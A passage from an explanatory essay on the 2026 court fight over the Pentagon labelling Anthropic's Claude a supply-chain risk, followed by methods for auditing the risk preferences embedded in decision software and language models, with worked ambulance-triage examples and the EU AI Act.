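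The contract was only part of the problem, because deleting a clause from it would not remove refusals like these, which are learned in training. Both sides can read the limits in a contract, but a learned refusal may appear only when someone makes the request.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. The company refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out.

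On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

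### Why two courts disagreed

The government had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Struck down the first designation |
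| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | Upheld the second designation, by two votes to one |

The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and that this violated the company's right to free speech.

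The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, whatever its motives (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic had admitted building restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would add more. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

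The two rulings can therefore both stand. Under the September ruling, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in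 three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### Who should set the limits

An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for its use of force. Nobody elected a company to decide how a country defends itself, and it answers mainly to its owners and customers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Soldiers could die if a commander discovers during an attack that the software will not perform a lawful task.

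This argument is strongest where elected legislators have written clear rules. But the law does not say how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, and the department's own directive leaves the human judgement it requires largely undefined. In such areas, "any lawful use" leaves the decision more to the department than to voters or Congress.

A developer knows how its product fails, and manufacturers can normally refuse to supply a product for a use they consider unsafe. The simulations give some support to this argument about reliability, since most models often changed their recommendations when asked the same question again, but they tested advice on nuclear policy, not the selection of targets. The department could answer the argument by testing the model for the task, and the argument would no longer hold if models became reliable enough.

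The argument about surveillance is different, because a more accurate model could make surveillance more intrusive. Anthropic's objection rests on a view about privacy, and legislators have a better claim than a company to settle questions of privacy. But refusing to help does not stop the government from using other software for surveillance.

The two principles are compatible up to a point. A government can decide how to use force, a company can decline to take part, and the government can then buy from somebody else. The remaining dispute is whether the government may also stop its contractors from using the company's products. It has a legitimate reason to do so where a contractor's system would depend on Claude in a military operation, but that reason does not extend to business unrelated to the military.

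OpenAI, another supplier, says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms sound much like those the department refused to accept from Anthropic. The contracts may differ in exact wording or in who enforces them, but OpenAI's summary does not show whether its contracts forbid anything the law allows.

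Neither Anthropic nor the department represents the people these limits would affect. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans. Its limit on weapons concerns autonomous warfare, so it would not protect civilians from an attack that Claude helped to plan and a human approved. The government represents Americans in general but also wants to keep the power to watch them, and civilians in other countries cannot vote for it.

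Their interests were also missing when the Washington court weighed the harms in April. It set the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). A former CIA director, other former security officials and Catholic theologians have since joined the case to support a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). But the judges have to decide whether the government followed procurement law and the Constitution, and cannot use the case to set a safe error rate for an autonomous weapon.

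Congress could set such limits itself. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and Amodei has called for regulation of all the leading US developers. A law would apply to every supplier, and Americans who might be surveilled could vote for or against the legislators who wrote it. Foreign civilians have no such vote, so they would still depend on those legislators to consider their interests.

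## How to find out whose preferences a tool contains

Legislators can limit the preferences in a tool only if somebody can find out what they are. Published accuracy figures are little help, because two equally accurate tools can differ greatly in how they balance missed cases against false alarms. An auditor has to reconstruct the preferences from the software's settings, its decisions and information from the people who approved it.

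### An audit in six steps

As an invented example, suppose a health service uses software on its urgent-care phone line. The software estimates the probability that each caller will have a medical emergency within 24 hours, and sends an ambulance if the probability is at least 5%. An auditor could take these steps:

1. List the affected persons. They include the callers, but also patients elsewhere who wait longer when an ambulance goes to someone who doesn't need it.
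2. Read the objective function, time horizon and threshold, along with any rule that overrides them. Here, a separate rule withholds ambulances from callers with a risk below 10% when fewer than three ambulances are free.
3. Work out the implied trade-offs. If the estimates are accurate, the 5% threshold treats one missed emergency as being as bad as 19 unnecessary ambulances.
4. Elicit the affected persons' own preferences and compare them with that exchange rate.
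5. Change each setting in turn, rerun past cases and count whose decisions change.
6. Record who approved each setting, what evidence they had and what objections they received.

The table shows invented results of the fifth step for 10,000 past calls.

| Change | Decisions that change | Callers under 65 | Callers 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold from 5% to 10% | 900 | 500 | 400 |
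| Predict emergencies over seven days instead of 24 hours | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| Remove the rule for busy periods | 200 | 40 | 160 |

Raising the threshold changes the most decisions overall, but the time horizon matters more for older callers. Suppose that 63 of the 900 callers who would lose an ambulance had real emergencies. Raising the threshold would then avoid 837 unnecessary trips and miss 63 emergencies, or about one missed emergency for every 13 unnecessary trips avoided. Callers who considered a missed emergency 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip would reject that change. These counts leave out patients waiting elsewhere, and the auditor would need dispatch records to include them.

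Changing one setting at a time can also miss how settings affect each other. In the planner for self-driving cars, the weight for the worst off had almost no influence once the power γ was high enough.

The record of approval should cover the designers' targets as well as the settings, because the settings often depend on the targets, as the alert costs in ACAS X did. It should also include warnings, such as a patient group's warning about the five-year limit in the UK liver score.

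People without access to the software can partly find out whose preferences a tool contains by submitting invented cases. Sarah Meredith did so when she changed her age in the online liver calculator.

### A preference that nobody wrote down

An auditor who read every setting could still miss a preference that emerges as the software learns. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies epsilon-greedy, a common method for software that learns from the results of its own decisions. The software tracks each option's average result and usually picks the option with the best average. With a small probability, ε, it picks at random, in case the averages are misleading. Its only objective is the best average result, so anyone reading that objective would expect the software to be risk-neutral.

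Suppose a safe option always pays 0, while a risky option pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both pay 0 on average. The software picks at random in 10% of rounds (ε = 10%) and otherwise takes the option with the higher average so far. If the risky option pays 1 on the first try, the software then takes it 95% of the time, so any later losses soon bring its average down. If it pays −1 on the first try, the software takes it only 5% of the time, or about once in 20 rounds, so its low average can last a long time. The software therefore avoids the risky option because it collects so little evidence about it, even though nothing in its objective penalises risk.

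According to a calculation based on this model, the software eventually takes the risky option in only about 22% of rounds when ε is fixed at 10%, and in about 7% when ε is fixed at 1%. A risk-neutral method would take it in half of the rounds. Haupt and Narayanan prove that if ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for the software to keep exploring, the probability of taking the safe option approaches 100%.

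The proof requires one option with a guaranteed result and others whose results vary symmetrically. In simulations without a guaranteed option, the software was still risk-averse, though not completely. The bias also lasted a long time when the risky option was slightly better on average, although the software does eventually learn to prefer a better option.

Haupt and Narayanan give lending as an example. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. After some early defaults, its software could stop lending to a group whose repayments vary more, even if that group repays just as much on average. The simulations use abstract options, so they do not show how often this happens in real lending.

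Removing the bias also involves choices. One correction divides each result by the square root of the probability that the software would take that option, which gives more weight to results from unlikely options. This restores risk neutrality between two options if the software explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the full probability makes the software risk-seeking, although statisticians would call the resulting estimates unbiased. A large enough bonus for options the software has rarely tried restores neutrality for any number of options.

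An auditor can test for this problem by running the learning process many times on options with the same average outcome but different spreads. For a tool that has finished learning, the auditor would also need to know how its developers collected the training data.

### Testing language models with gambles

A language model usually has no setting for risk, so researchers offer it gambles. In the December 2025 version of their study, Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five tasks, repeating each task 100 times. In two tasks, the models described their own attitude to risk, either by choosing a category or by rating it on a scale from 0 to 10. In another, they chose one of six options, each with equal chances of a low and a high payoff.

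| Option | Low payoff | High payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 |

A model that chooses A gives up eight units of average payoff to avoid all risk. A risk-neutral model is indifferent between E and F, and a risk-seeking one chooses F. In the remaining tasks, the model decided how much of $10 to bet on a gamble and how to divide $100 between a stock fund and government bonds.

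On the 0 to 10 scale, one model averaged 0 and another 8.11. The models' ranking from cautious to bold stayed fairly stable when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, especially in the stock-fund task.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, the model whose ethical answers changed most.

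| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Option chosen (A = 1, F = 6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Share put in the stock fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the share of ethical test questions answered correctly went with a 2% to 8% fall in willingness to take risks. Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore unintentionally make its financial advice more cautious.

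Instructions did not always reverse this. When the researchers told the fully trained Mistral to be risk-loving, it still bet nothing out of $10. A version trained only for harmlessness bet $9.00 under the same instruction, compared with $8.16 for the untrained model. A hospital or bank that instructs a model to match its own risk attitude should therefore check that the instruction works.

The evidence that ethical training causes caution is weaker than it seems from the number of trials, because it comes from only five models. GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of the ethical questions correctly, barely changed. Among existing models, safety rankings explained only about 9% of the variation in risk rankings.

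The wording of the $10 bet is also ambiguous. The prompt gives a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". If the player also gets the stake back, betting all $10 gains $1.55 on average. If the player doesn't, the same bet loses $1.75 on average, and a risk-neutral player should bet nothing. A model that bets nothing may be cautious or may have interpreted the prompt the second way.

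The training may have changed the models' predictions as well as their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked versions of Mistral to predict companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full training. How much a company will invest is a question of fact, so risk aversion should not affect the answer. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because when a model answered that the transcript held no information, the researchers scored the answer as 0, the same as a prediction of no change.

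None of the tasks concerned health or safety, and the losses never fell on anyone else. People's attitudes to risk in one area are a weak guide to their attitudes in another. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at around 0.5, so a person's attitude to financial risk accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in attitudes to health risk. Language models may not show even this much consistency.

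A test for a medical tool should therefore use medical choices. For example, researchers could replace the payoffs in the six options with months of life and make clear that the months belong to a patient. ValuePrism uses medical dilemmas, but it measures priorities between ethical principles, not attitudes to risk.

### Asking the people affected

Once an auditor knows a tool's trade-offs, they need to know the preferences of the people it affects in order to compare the two. Decision curve analysis can show which exchange rates between benefit and harm would make a tool worth using, but not which of those rates patients would choose.

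Health researchers often use a standard gamble. A person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a gamble between full health and death, and the researcher varies the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens at an 80% chance of full health, the illness has a utility of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, as *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains. In a time trade-off, the person chooses between a longer life with the illness and a shorter one in full health. Someone who considers seven healthy years as good as ten with the illness gives it a utility of 0.7. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles and found that the time trade-off was the most widely used method, at 40%.

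Suppose one patient gave both of these answers about an illness that would follow a missed diagnosis, and that an unnecessary operation would cause a harm of 0.02 on the same scale. With the standard gamble answer, the harm of a missed diagnosis is 0.2, which gives an exchange rate of ten to one and a threshold of 9.1%. With the time trade-off answer, the harm is 0.3, which gives 15 to one and a threshold of 6.25%. If the patient's risk were 8%, the tool would recommend the operation if it used the time trade-off answer, but not if it used the standard gamble answer.

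The methods differ because each measures something besides the illness. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that people have trouble with probabilities and may dislike taking risks. Someone who dislikes risk will refuse the standard gamble unless the odds are very good, which makes the illness look milder. The time trade-off mixes the value of health with its duration. Someone who cares little about distant years will readily give some up, which makes the illness look worse.

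A tool that makes decisions under uncertainty should arguably reflect a patient's dislike of risk. But utilities from a standard gamble already include that dislike, so a designer who uses them and then adds an adjustment for risk aversion counts it twice.

Studies that use the same method can still produce different results. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) report in *Time trade-off* that researchers have no agreed way to set up the task, so values from different studies are not comparable. An auditor who compares groups of patients should therefore ask them all the same questions in the same way.

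Economists often use price lists to measure attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one with ten lines, each offering a choice between a safer bet, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both bets, the chance of the higher payoff rises from 10% on the first line to 100% on the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier bet on the fifth line. Someone who still chooses the safer bet on the sixth gives up an average of 51 cents for more certainty. The lists are demanding to complete, and the order of the lines may influence the answers.

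In the experiment with this list, people were more risk-averse with real payments than with hypothetical ones, and their caution grew with the stakes only when the payments were real. A survey about imaginary emergencies may therefore underestimate how cautious people would be in a real one, and researchers cannot test this by putting participants in real emergencies.

Observing real choices avoids that problem and does not depend on memory, but records often omit the options a person turned down. An observer may also read a preference into a choice the person hardly thought about. Many affected people have never made the relevant choice at all. A pedestrian, for example, has never chosen how late a car should brake.

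According to the research that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, different methods give the same person different scores for caution and also rank people in different orders. If every method ranked people in the same order, an auditor could convert one scale into another. Because the order depends on the method, the auditor can't even be sure which patients would want the lower threshold.

A simple question may work better. In the German survey, people's ratings of their general willingness to take risks predicted fairly well how they behaved in experiments with real payments. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend sorting people into a few broad groups, asking about the area in which the tool will operate, and making the questions resemble real decisions. For the ambulance software, an auditor might ask callers whether they would accept about 5, 20 or 50 unnecessary ambulances to avoid one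 missed emergency. If most chose 50, the auditor could tell that the 5% threshold was too high for them without needing an exact figure.

Whom researchers ask also matters. In a 2022 study of a severe inherited skin disease, *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, members of the British public valued written descriptions of life with the disease. Asking the public is reasonable if the public pays for treatment, but people who have only read about a condition may value it differently from those who live with it. The kidney surveys had the same weakness.

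Yu and colleagues describe a way to combine a group's views, in which members write down their preferences privately, discuss them and then vote. Writing first makes it harder for a confident speaker to sway everyone, but the result can still differ from what any particular patient wants. An auditor should therefore publish the spread of answers along with the average.

### One set of choices, several explanations

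Suppose the auditor can't see inside the ambulance software and finds only that it sends an ambulance whenever a caller's true risk is at least 5%. The software may estimate risk accurately and treat a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Or it may overestimate risk and give missed emergencies less weight than that.

Let *o* be the true odds of an emergency, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let *k* be the factor by which the software multiplies those odds, and R its exchange rate. It sends an ambulance when

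*k* × *o* ≥ 1/R, which rearranges to *o* ≥ 1/(*k* × R).

Its choices therefore depend only on the product of *k* and R. The table shows four versions of the software for which that product is 19.

| Software's estimate when the true risk is 5% | *k* | Exchange rate R |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.49 | 39 to 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 19 | 1 to 1 |

All four would send ambulances to the same callers, so the auditor could not tell them apart even with a million more decisions. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If the software sends ambulances to older callers at a lower true risk than younger ones, it may overestimate older people's risk or give their emergencies more weight.

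*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It describes a decision-maker as a set of goals combined with a planner, which turns the goals into choices. Any goals can fit the observed choices if the planner is strange enough. For example, the ambulance software could have the goal of missing emergencies and a planner that always picks the worst action for that goal. It would behave exactly like software that tries to catch emergencies.

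Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out that explanation, even though most people would dismiss it as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as a planner that makes the observed choices whatever the goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these.

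They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that do not come from the choices themselves, such as which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. Their paper is about inferring human goals. A software auditor is in a better position, because the auditor may be able to read the code and design documents, and can assume that the developers of an ambulance service's software did not set out to miss emergencies. This assumption rules out the reversed goals, but it doesn't show whether the exchange rate is nine to one or 19 to one.

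Software that infers preferences can hide this problem by always giving an answer. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) describes a program that infers a decision-maker's risk aversion by posing a series of problems. When the true attitude was not on its list of candidates, the program selected the closest one. Similarly, an auditor who assumes the estimates are accurate will always find an exchange rate, even if it is wrong.

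The auditor can tell the explanations apart with calibration data, which pair the software's own probability estimates with what happened to the callers. If the software gave 2,000 callers a risk of about 10%, and 100 of them had emergencies, their true risk was about 5%. The software therefore roughly doubles the odds, and its exchange rate is nine to one. With 2,000 callers, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 6%. With 200 callers and ten emergencies, the range would be about 2.4% to 9%, which is too wide to be much use. The health service would also have to follow up callers who did not get an ambulance, because some of their emergencies might never reach its records.

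The right fix depends on which explanation is true. If the software overestimates risk, its developer might correct the estimates and leave the threshold at 10%. The software would then stop sending ambulances to callers with a true risk between 5% and 10%. But whoever approved the software may have chosen the threshold by looking at its results, and wanted those callers to get an ambulance. Correcting the estimates alone would change the policy, even though it looks like a technical repair.

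Choices involving losses of different sizes can separate a dislike of risk from a belief that the illness itself is worse, but calibration data cannot. In the invented example of the two patients, a threshold of 3.5% fitted both a risk-averse patient and a risk-neutral person who thought the illness was worse. If the illness became half as bad, the risk-neutral person's threshold would double to about 7%, while the risk-averse patient's would rise to about 13%. An auditor can put such pairs of cases to a language model or to patients, as long as the answers are based on the probabilities in the question.

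### What European law would show an auditor

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some of the documents an auditor would want. Developers of high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage, must document what a system is designed to optimise and explain their main design choices. These documents cover much of the second step of the audit. Regulators can demand them, but developers need not publish them. Hospitals and other users receive instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks.

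Public bodies and some private organisations must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the harms those groups may suffer, and report the results to a regulator. The Act encourages them to involve representatives of those groups but does not require it. It also does not require anyone to state an error exchange rate or compare it with the one the affected people would choose. A hospital could therefore comply without asking patients how many false alarms they would accept.

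The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they will not cover most of the tools whose errors affect strangers. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own safety laws. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require an army using targeting software to document its threshold or identify the civilians it put at risk.
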